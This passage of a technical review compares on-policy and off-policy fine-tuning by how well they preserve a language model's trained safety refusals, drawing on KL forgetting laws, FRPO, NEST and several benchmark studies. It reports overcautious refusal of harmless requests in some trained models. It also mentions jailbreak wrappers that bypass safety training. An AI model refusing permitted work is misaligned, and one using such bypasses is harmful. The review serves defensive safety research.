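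In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions trained a student on-policy to be safer, but the student did not pick up the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests. The paper reports no off-policy run for comparison, so on-policy sampling may not be the reason.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tests whether refusals survive further fine-tuning better if a model learned them on-policy. One teacher was a 1.7B model whose safety training had begun in pretraining, and the students were copies of another 1.7B model. After distillation, attacks succeeded against each student less than 3% of the time. The students then went through further fine-tuning, which the paper treats separately from fine-tuning on harmful data. The attack success rate rose to 5.16% for the student that had learned on-policy and to 15.47% for the one that had learned off-policy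 from the same kind of teacher. It reached 15.82% for a student whose teacher had acquired its safety only in post-training, so the choice of teacher mattered about as much as the sampling. The on-policy training in this study came before the task that eroded refusals, whereas a developer who receives a finished safety-trained model can choose only how to train it on the new task.

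## Whether drift on the new task predicts lost refusals

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy training in two steps. Training on a model's own samples keeps its KL divergence from the starting model small on the new task, and a small divergence leads to less forgetting. Their theorem on KL-minimal solutions concerns only the first step. The second rests on what they call an empirical forgetting law, the observation that $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. If the law held for refusals, a developer could judge the risk of losing them during arithmetic training without sending the model any harmful requests.

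### The curve in ParityMNIST

Looking for such a law takes hundreds of training runs, which would require a lot of compute with language models. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used their small network for clothing and handwritten digits, a setting they call ParityMNIST. They first trained it on 500 images of each kind, giving each digit a random label of the right parity (even or odd). They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at sorting clothing.

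They compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, to SFT on two arbitrary sets of labels. One was the earlier set, with a single label for each parity, and the other used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Suppose the starting network gives each of the five correct labels a probability of 20%. If SFT on the single label raises that label to 99% and the other four split the rest equally, the network has moved 3.19 nats from its starting point. With two labels at 49.5% each, it has moved 2.09 nats, and neither change makes it any better at telling even digits from odd ones.

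With 15 learning rates and checkpoints saved during training, each method produced about 500 models. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL, the models from all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The two sets of SFT labels led to different trade-offs between new and old accuracy, but their points lay on the same curve. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

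| What changed | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Outputs, KL with the starting model first | 0.96 |
| Outputs, KL with the trained model first | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs, squared (L2) distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
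| Internal activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The importance-weighted measure used data from the old task and still did much worse than KL measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues also examined whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a few weights. In their runs, this sparsity came from a low-precision number format that rounded small updates away. At higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

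A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence when many of the points are checkpoints from the same runs. Longer training and higher learning rates tend to increase both KL and forgetting, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. The shared curve is better evidence, because the methods could easily have produced separate curves. In the language models, the quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

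### Two interventions

Two further experiments intervened on training instead of only observing how drift and forgetting vary together. The first used SFT on the always-correct labels closest to the network's starting outputs, and it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the example, these labels would give each correct digit a probability of 20%, so training would not push the network to change. On-policy sampling is therefore unnecessary for limiting forgetting in this setting if the training labels are close enough to the network's existing outputs.

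This test can't show that KL itself is what matters, because labels near the starting network's own distribution are also more varied and more probable under that network, and they produce smaller updates. ParityMNIST has only ten possible outputs, so these properties are nearly impossible to separate.

The other experiment used SFT to train a student on the outputs of a network that had already been through reinforcement learning, so that the student would learn the same final behaviour by a different method. With suitable settings, the student matched its teacher on both digits and clothing to within noise. This suggests that, at least for a small classifier, the final distribution matters more than how training reaches it. The earlier results with saved GRPO answers mostly support the same view in language models.

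Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the angle between each individual update and the direction that most increases errors on clothing. Updates that caused a larger change in KL on the digits tended to point more in that direction. This partly answers the worry that drift and forgetting merely accumulate together, since an angle doesn't depend on how long training has lasted or how large the step is. The result is still a correlation, and it comes from the toy network.

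### Language models that don't fit

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smaller language models, estimating $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ from 100 evaluation examples per run. Each cell gives the KL, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and trained task | Self-SFT | SFT on the 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
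| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and drop is 0.52. Its square, 0.27, is comparable in scale to the 0.71 from Shenfeld and colleagues, and means that a straight line accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Without the six GRPO runs, the correlation falls to 0.37.

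The two kinds of SFT fit the law badly. In four of the six rows, the model forgot less in the run with the larger KL. Some of these reversals are small enough to be noise, but SFT on the larger model's MMLU answers gave Qwen three times the KL that Self-SFT did, and Qwen still lost about two points less. The same KL also doesn't correspond to the same amount of forgetting on every task. Llama lost nothing on average after GRPO on Countdown, where its KL was 70.6, but lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, where its KL was 39.3.

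One could defend the law by limiting it to a single model and task, which is a fair reading of the toy experiment. But that leaves only three runs per row here, and the only pattern common to all six rows is that GRPO does best on both measures. On-policy sampling could produce that pattern even if KL played no role, for instance if it reduced drift and protected old skills through separate mechanisms.

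Nie's comparison of SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation used a different measure of drift, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares two collections of samples by how similar their members are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)],$$

where $s$ and $s'$ come from one model, $t$ and $t'$ from the other, and $k$ is a similarity score that is highest for identical items. If the two collections come from the same distribution, samples are as similar across them as within them, and the result is zero. Nie applied this to partly written answers, described by simple features of their wording.

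| Run | MMD from the starting model | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 1.00 |
| Stress SFT | 0.01093 | 0.83 |
| Distillation from stress SFT | 0.01092 | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01098 | 0.99 |
| Distillation from mild SFT | 0.01470 | 0.98 |

Three runs drifted almost equally far and kept 83%, 95% and 99% of their scores on the retention tests. The run that drifted furthest kept 98%. Nie had expected drift to explain forgetting, but concluded that the amount of drift is not enough to explain it. These results are evidence against drift in general as a predictor, but they do not directly test the KL law. Two models can use much the same words while giving them very different probabilities, and a measure of drift based on wording would barely reflect the difference.

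### What a mediation claim requires

The claim that on-policy training preserves refusals by keeping drift small is about mediation, meaning that sampling affects drift, which in turn affects refusals. Showing that on-policy runs drift less and lose fewer refusals is not enough to establish this.

As an invented example, suppose an off-policy run drifts 0.5 nats on arithmetic and its refusal rate falls 14 points, while an on-policy run drifts 0.1 nats and its refusal rate falls 2 points. The gap is 12 points. Now suppose we limit an off-policy run to 0.1 nats of drift. If its refusal rate also falls 2 points, drift accounts for the whole gap. If it falls 8, limiting drift prevented 6 points of the loss, and the other 6 points of the gap must come from something else about on-policy training. We can't distinguish these cases using only the first two runs, because they differ in both sampling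 and drift.

The method of reducing drift also matters, because a lower learning rate might protect refusals in ways unrelated to KL on arithmetic prompts. It would be better to vary drift by several methods and see whether refusals follow the same curve each time. A KL penalty could reduce drift in SFT. In GRPO, a small bonus for an arbitrary solution format could increase drift while the model still trained on its own samples. If the extra drift led to the loss of as many refusals as the same drift does under SFT, the law would have passed a serious test. All the runs would need to reach the same arithmetic accuracy.

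The ParityMNIST interventions partly address this for a small classifier, but nobody appears to have done the equivalent for refusals. Later theory doesn't fill the gap. *Denser ≠ Better* derives extra forgetting from the extra drift of its self-distillation teacher, but it assumes the link between KL and forgetting.

### Safety measured against KL

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, plotted safety against drift. They used GRPO to train Mistral 7B and four Qwen2.5 models, from 3B to 32B parameters, to respond safely to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school maths with various learning rates, for one or two epochs, updating either all the weights or a small set of added ones. The safety reward, based on automatic ratings of harm, fell as the per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew, though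 it fell less in the larger models. At a per-token KL of about 0.3, a separate helpfulness score also collapsed.

Up to this point the results agree with the forgetting law. But Sabbaghi and colleagues went on to change the safety training, and the curve moved. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), prepares a model for later training whose purpose nobody yet knows. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the current policy $\pi$. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all policies $Q$ within a certain KL of it:

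$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\ \text{KL}(Q\|\pi)\,\le\,\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]$$

There is also the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. Nobody can search through every such $Q$, but for a suitable $\lambda$ the problem reduces to maximising

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

which gives extra weight to bad responses. Take $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used in the main safety experiments. A policy that earns 1 on nine responses out of ten and 0 on the tenth has an average reward of 0.9, but scores only 0.45 here. A policy that always earns 0.8 scores 0.8. GRPO would prefer the first policy and FRPO the second, because a small shift in probability towards the bad response would quickly ruin the first.

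Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen on the same safety data with FRPO and with GRPO, keeping the KL from the original model similar. They then fine-tuned the Mistral models in 48 ways, varying the data, learning rate and training length. The FRPO model kept a higher safety reward than the GRPO model across the range of KL. FRPO models also refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench than GRPO models did after SFT on Alpaca or on school maths. The extra refusals did not come from learning less of the new task. After maths training, the Mistral models scored 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, and their scores on three other benchmarks were within a point of each other.

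The same amount of drift can therefore reduce safety by different amounts in two models, depending on how they were trained to be safe. KL may be useful for ranking training runs that start from the same model, but a KL limit chosen for one model may be too loose for another. KL also didn't predict every behaviour equally well. When the learning rate on Alpaca was ten times higher, KL rose slightly and safety fell slightly, but helpfulness fell sharply.

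The advantage of FRPO was less clear when the later training was on-policy. After GRPO training that rewarded helpful answers, smaller values of $\lambda$ preserved more safety but reduced helpfulness somewhat, so the methods fell at different points on the same trade-off. The study doesn't compare on-policy and off-policy fine-tuning at equal KL, so it can't show whether drift explains the difference between them.

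An automatic safety score can also be misleading. One of the other models tested, which earlier developers had trained to resist tampering, seemed to become less harmful during maths training. But its helpfulness had dropped to about 0.1 by then, so it could no longer write useful answers, including to harmful requests.

### How the model first learned to refuse

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suggest why some refusals are so easy to lose in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They gave two safety-trained models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of the responses to harmless instructions and in more than 20% of those to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Zhang and colleagues call such a stock reply an outlier mode, because the model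 gives it to many different requests and would otherwise rarely write it.

In one test, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but irrelevant sentence, or a response written for the particular request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, as if it were memorising the refusal like any other string. Before this training, the fixed refusal produced a gradient eight times as large as the tailored responses did (58.6 against 7.3), which shows how unlike the model's own output the fixed refusal was. This difference doesn't directly explain later forgetting, since the gradient shrinks once the model has learned the sentence.

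Their alternative, NEST, trains the model on responses that explain what is wrong with a request and suggest something safer. They trained three base models on 1,000 harmful requests with different kinds of safe response, mixed with 9,000 ordinary examples, and then ran SFT on 10,000 harmless examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after that last stage.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary responses from a chat model | NEST |
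|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

NEST models were the safest of the three at both stages, but they had the smallest rise in harmful responses only on Llama. On Qwen, harmful responses rose by 29.9 points with NEST and by 25.6 with fixed refusals, so NEST stayed safer only because it had started with a large enough lead. The result closest to arithmetic training also comes from Llama. After SFT on school maths, Llama's refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% if it had learned fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% if it had learned with NEST.

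Zhang and colleagues suggest using perplexity under the original model to predict which safe responses will last. Within each pairing of model and data set, higher perplexity correlated with a larger later increase in harm, at between 0.49 and 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.28 when all pairings were pooled. A cleaner test used preference training, with every candidate response sampled from the same model. When the preferred responses were the safe ones with the lowest perplexity, the rate of harmful responses later rose from 14.8% to 58.6%. When they were the safe ones with the highest perplexity, it rose from 12.9% to 65.8%.

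These experiments don't isolate what makes a refusal durable. NEST refusals averaged 71 words and fixed refusals 17, and the two kinds also differed in variety and in how closely they addressed the request. All the later training was SFT, so it is unknown whether GRPO would erase fixed refusals as readily. Still, models that went through identical later training ended with very different refusal rates. The results of comparing SFT and GRPO on a single starting model may therefore depend as much on how that model learned to refuse as on the two methods.

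### What arithmetic prompts can't show

The forgetting law uses drift on prompts for the new task because nobody can list everything a language model might forget. Researchers studying refusals know which behavior to check, so they can measure drift on harmful requests directly.

Drift on the new task can be very small even when the model loses many of its refusals. Suppose arithmetic training raises the model's score for opening a response with "Sure" by 3 on every prompt. On arithmetic questions, the probability of this opening rises twentyfold, but only from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and the KL is about 0.00016 nats. On one harmful request, the model had opened with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. The same change in score cuts the refusals to 31%, a KL of 0.77 nats. A developer measuring drift only on arithmetic prompts would see almost none, and mixing in a few harmful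 requests would help little. If they made up 1% of the prompts, this change would add less than 0.01 nats to the average.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* proves that KL on an old task's own prompts limits how much performance on that task can fall. For refusals, a standard inequality gives a simple version:

$$|\text{change in refusal rate}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)},$$

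with the KL taken over whole responses and averaged over harmful requests. If it is 0.02 nats, the refusal rate can't have changed by more than 10 points on those requests.

*DataShield* (2026) rated harmless training examples by their risk to safety, fine-tuned a model on the low-risk ones, and compared it with the original model on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions. The per-token KL divergence between the two remained very small.

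A developer could do the same throughout arithmetic training. Before training starts, the model writes responses $y_i$ to a held-out set of $n$ harmful requests $h_i$. At each checkpoint, a program reads off the probability that the current model gives to those saved responses and computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln \pi_0(y_i \mid h_i) - \ln \pi(y_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

This estimates the KL on harmful requests without generating any new text. It is best to add up the per-token values over each response instead of averaging them. In a response of 100 tokens, the earlier example's fall in refusals from 99% to 50%, a KL of 0.64 nats, would average only 0.0064 nats per token. Reporting the first ten tokens separately would also help, since they usually determine whether the model refuses.

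A large KL would not prove that the model had lost refusals, because switching from one polite refusal to another also produces a large KL. The developer would still have to sample new responses and count the refusals, both on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look dangerous. Plotting those counts against KL on arithmetic and KL on harmful requests, for on-policy and off-policy runs from the same starting model, would show whether drift on arithmetic helps predict refusals beyond what drift on harmful requests already predicts.

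## What comparisons that measured safety can and cannot attribute

Some researchers have counted harmful responses after each kind of training instead of measuring drift. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. They attribute the difference to the reward, which is a rival to the sampling explanation. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because the SFT models differed from the reinforcement learning models in far more than the source of the training text.

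### Six reinforcement-learning runs and two SFT models

All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Cho and colleagues trained three of the six reinforcement learning models themselves and took the other three from other developers. Five of the six were trained on maths and one on code. Both SFT models, OpenThinker and s1.1, were public releases trained to reason from other models' solutions.

Each model answered 1,418 unsafe prompts: 1,000 from BeaverTails (a broad collection of harmful requests), 178 instructions to write hate speech, 100 prompts about physical dangers, 100 harmful questions and 40 prompts on divisive topics such as immigration. One program rated the harm in each response from 0 to 4, and another, the HarmBench classifier, gave a yes or no. The headline figures come from the classifier. On the 0-to-4 scale, the average harm score changed by −0.02 after reinforcement learning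 and +0.83 after SFT.

If we weight the published rates by the size of each prompt set, we reproduce both headline figures to within 0.1 percentage points, so we can use the same calculation for each model separately. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful and the change in percentage points.

| Starting model | Later training | BeaverTails | Change, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
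| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, maths | 26.1 → 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, maths | 62.6 → 52.6 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, maths | 62.6 → 38.0 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.3 → 14.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 14.3 → 17.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, maths | 9.9 → 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | +15.2 |
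| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | +34.3 |

The average fall in harmful responses comes entirely from the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had never had safety training. Harmful responses increased in each of the other four runs. Only the Instruct models had trained refusals to lose, and their rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 2.3 points across three runs.

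Even the maths model's drop in harmful responses may not mean it became safer. After GRPO, its harmful rate on BeaverTails fell by ten points, but its average score on the 0-to-4 scale barely changed, from 2.90 to 2.86. The HarmBench classifier counts a response as harmful only if the harm is unambiguous and more than minimal. A model that still tried to comply but gave less usable help would produce both results.

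The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the rise in the 32B model. The rise is nearly four standard errors on BeaverTails, and the result from the other scorer also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. However, this comes from a single training run, and the rise is much smaller than in either SFT model.

The published 95% interval for reinforcement learning, a fall of 2.3 to 4.1 points, treats every pair of responses as a separate observation. If each of the six runs counts once, the standard error of the average is about 4 points, which is too large to tell whether reinforcement learning tends to raise or lower the rate. The reported p-values of 0.97 and 1.00 come from a one-sided test for an increase. They mean the pooled data show no increase, but the rate could still have risen in every safety-trained model.

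### A bound that leaves out sampling

Cho and colleagues' theory starts from the possible token paths $r$ that a response to prompt $x$ can take. Each path has a probability $g_x(r)$ of earning the reward and a probability $s_x(r)$ of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each path by $w_x(r) = e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The change in the probability of a safe response is then

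$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s_x] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s_x, w_x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w_x]}.$$

The theorem gives this as an upper bound on the size of the change, though the proof establishes equality. If safety and success are independent across paths, the covariance is zero and training does not change safety.

A starting model might refuse a computer-security question with probability 0.4, give a careful correct answer with probability 0.3, and give a correct answer that would help an attacker with probability 0.3. The first two responses are safe, so the model responds safely 70% of the time. The checker marks refusals as wrong. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for 7B models, which makes the refusal's share of the best policy practically zero. The two answers then split the probability equally, and only 50% of responses are safe. On "What is 17 × 6?", every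 response is safe, so the covariance is zero whatever the reward is.

The formula describes the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty, regardless of the source or age of the training responses. An off-policy method that reached the same policy would therefore be exactly as safe. If the reward's independence from safety protects refusals, reinforcement learning on old arithmetic samples should preserve refusals as well as ordinary GRPO does, provided it reaches the same policy.

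The bound applies separately to each prompt in the training objective. In arithmetic training, those prompts are arithmetic questions, which the model wasn't refusing before training. To extend the bound to harmful requests, Cho and colleagues suggest a reward that is zero outside the target task. The reward then weights every path equally, so the best policy on a harmful request is the starting model's own. But the KL penalty keeps the model at that policy only if the training prompts include harmful requests. If they don't, the objective doesn't constrain how the model responds to such requests, and what happens to refusals depends on the parameters that refusal and arithmetic share.

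The theory also can't explain why SFT would do worse. If a model could adjust its behaviour on each prompt separately, as the proof assumes, SFT on arithmetic wouldn't affect refusals either.

For cases where safety and success are related, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case limit, the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two policies. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a very small $\beta$, this comes to $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$, where $p$ is the starting model's success rate on the prompt. In the security example, the limit is 0.82 and the actual change is 0.20. When the model succeeds half the time or less, the limit is uninformative because it is at least 1, and a probability can't change by more than 1.

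### What else separated the SFT models

The SFT models had learned much more. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3% at the start and 16.7% after reinforcement learning, a difference of one problem. The SFT models, OpenThinker and s1.1, scored 60.0% and 53.3%. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went from 81.6% to 82.2% after reinforcement learning, while OpenThinker scored 93.2% and s1.1 scored 91.6%. The models are therefore far from matched on task gain. The GRPO model's 5.8-point rise on BeaverTails is also more worrying than it looks beside the SFT figures, because it came with so little task gain.

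Learning to reason at length may itself weaken safety, whoever writes the reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models without safety training for their reasoning were less safe than the models they came from. The clearest evidence involves no training difference. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a visible chain of reasoning. On prompts about deception, its safety score was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it, from the same weights. (Jia and colleagues also found reinforcement learning better than SFT for safety, but there safety was the goal of training, so the result doesn't bear on retention.)

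The two SFT models also differ by 19 points, which is more than the 11 points between OpenThinker and the 32B model trained with GRPO. Both SFT models started from the same model and used the same kind of loss, so their data and training settings must account for the 19-point gap. Either could also account for much of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning.

The missing run is SFT on the same maths questions, from the same Instruct model, with ordinary worked solutions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) includes a similar run, in which fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially lowered the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. So SFT on school maths can reduce safety without long reasoning traces, but that experiment has no GRPO run for comparison. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested both kinds of later training, but again on different tasks.

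*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with a larger collection of released models. It groups reasoning models by whether SFT, GRPO or distillation produced them and compares each with an instruction-tuned baseline. Under neutral instructions, which neither encouraged nor forbade toxic text, average toxicity was 31.4% for the GRPO models, 41.9% for the SFT models, 20.3% for the distilled models and 17.7% for the baselines. We can't attribute the GRPO models' average to GRPO alone, because one of them, DeepScaleR, was a distilled model before it went through reinforcement learning, so its difference from the baseline reflects both stages.

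### Refusing, helping and doing harm

These studies measure "safety" in several different ways. A response that doesn't refuse can still be harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* gives the example of a fine-tuned Llama model that was asked for insults to use on a relative and produced a bland remark about the economy. The automatic judge marked the request as fulfilled. As fine-tuning went on, this model complied with more requests for hate speech, but the average toxicity of its responses changed little, while a Mistral model's responses became more toxic.

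A harm score therefore reflects both a model's willingness to comply with a harmful request and its ability to do so. In StrongREJECT, which *TamperBench* (2026) uses, a judge separately assesses whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its response was, and the score combines these assessments. The refusal assessment is the relevant one for measuring refusal retention.

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases, but this misses refusals in unfamiliar words and counts responses that apologise and then comply. In a comparison of SFT with GRPO, the error would probably make GRPO look better at preserving refusals, because SFT on a teacher's text changes a model's wording more. An SFT model that still refused, but in the teacher's style, could be miscounted as complying. *SafeSteer* used a list of phrases and added a judge model to correct the count for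 its teacher. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) ran a phrase search on responses to 520 harmful requests and checked it against a harm score from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, the scores had spread over the range from 2 to 5, so the model's behaviour had changed, not just the wording of its refusals.

Different judges also give conflicting results. In Cho and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average harm score on BeaverTails fell from 1.45 to 1.20 after GRPO training on coding, while the rate from the HarmBench classifier rose by half a point.

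The choice of prompts can affect measured safety more than the choice of judge. Using a single judge, *GR-SAP* (2026) found harmful response rates for a Qwen2.5 model of 0.7% on one standard set and 41.5% on WildJailbreak. It found 0.9% on BeaverTails, while Cho and colleagues found 14.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their own sample of BeaverTails, with a different judge and a different way of posing the requests.

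Part of that second difference may arise because Cho and colleagues began each reply with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. The first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses, so this removes the point at which it would most often have refused. Every reply in their own reinforcement-learning runs also began with these words, so the format was familiar to those models when they were tested on harmful requests, but may not have been to the SFT models. Scores changed when they left out the opening words, but they tried this only on the 32B model trained with GRPO.

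All 1,418 of the study's prompts were unsafe, so it can't show whether any model had begun to refuse harmless requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to test only unsafe prompts. It trained five models only on refusals. Their refusals of harmful requests reached a ceiling within a few steps, and by step 10 three of them were also refusing more than 80% of harmless requests. The other two passed 80% by step 30.

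Later training can increase refusals on some prompts while reducing them on others. In Kini and colleagues' audit, instruction-tuned models declined to judge 0.5% of short ethical scenarios, compared with 15.8% for GRPO models, 32.0% for distilled models and 82.7% for SFT models. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, where declining is the right response, refusals fell from 24.5% to 16.7% with GRPO and to 8.2% with distillation, but rose to 77.4% with SFT. Neither kind of prompt is a harmful request, but whether GRPO appears to increase or reduce refusals depends on which kind is counted.

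### How many prompts, how many runs

Suppose a model refuses 88% of 200 harmful requests. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{200}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points. If a second model refuses 83%, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points when the two models answer different requests, and the gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

Giving both models the same requests helps, because only the requests on which they disagree carry information about the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model refuses and $c$ the number that only the second refuses. The standard error is then

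$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 16$, $c = 6$ and $n = 200$, the difference is still 5 points, but its standard error falls to 2.3 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point at the same rate of disagreement would take about 1,100 requests.

Testing on more requests does not reduce the variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* trained each model five times with different random seeds. In the worst case, a Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% of harmful requests in one run and 82% in another. A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. Five runs of each method would reduce that to about 2.5. Sampling the responses also adds noise, since the same fine-tuned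 model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and complied on another.

Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance under these conditions. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* compared four ways of ordering the training examples in 15 settings. Random order came out best in four, about as many as chance would produce, and the paper does not claim that order matters.

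Cho and colleagues' SFT effect is far too large to be noise of this kind, but their reinforcement-learning changes of 0.6 and 2.3 points in the 7B Instruct models could be.

### Studies that changed the source and measured safety

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have trained the same safety-trained model on the same harmless task, once with GRPO and once with well-tuned SFT, and reported refusals separately. Chen and colleagues trained such pairs but reported their two safety sets only as part of an average. Joshi and colleagues' comparison of SDFT with SFT comes closest, and the method that better preserved refusals differed between bar-exam questions and chemistry. The remaining studies vary the source of the training text but use no task reward.

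The idea that training on familiar text might protect refusals predates the 2025 findings. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) had the starting model rewrite each supplied answer in its own words before SFT, partly to limit the loss of safety alignment.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested the idea directly. It trained Llama-3.2-1B on the Dolly and Alpaca questions, either with the supplied answers or with answers the model itself had already written, five times each. The model complied with far fewer harmful requests when it trained on its own answers than when it trained on the supplied ones. Training on its own Dolly answers made it slightly safer after one epoch, but by the end of training it was slightly less safe than at the start.

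This is good evidence that the mechanics of fine-tuning alone don't erase refusals, but weaker evidence that self-written text protects refusals while a model learns something, because here there was nothing to learn. Nobody had filtered the model's answers for correctness, and SFT on a model's unfiltered samples gives an average update of about zero at the start. The model therefore mostly stayed the same in that run, whereas training on supplied answers changed it.

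In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with less reassuring results. They trained versions of the model on Dolly questions answered by people, by four different models or by the model itself, and scored harm and quality separately from 1 to 5. On plain harmful requests, most responses were high in quality and low in harm. The exceptions came from the version trained on human answers, which gave a number of harmful, low-quality responses.

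They then wrapped the requests in text designed to bypass safety training. Across the untrained model and the three trained versions, 39.4% of responses now scored at least 4 for both harm and quality. The version trained on its own answers produced 36.3% of these responses, compared with an equal share of 25%. Training on its own answers had preserved its writing quality, which made its harmful responses more useful to an attacker in a way that refusal counts alone would not show.

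*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) comes closest to testing how fresh sampling itself affects refusals. The teacher is the current model with a short cue, such as the word "Excellent", added to its prompt, and each updated model becomes the next teacher. The student writes the training text without the cue in the on-policy version, while the teacher writes it with the cue in the off-policy version. Three runs of each version used only harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in SORRY-Bench that the models complied with.

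| Model | Before | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 53 | 83 |
| Phi-4 14B | 26 | 70 | 70 |

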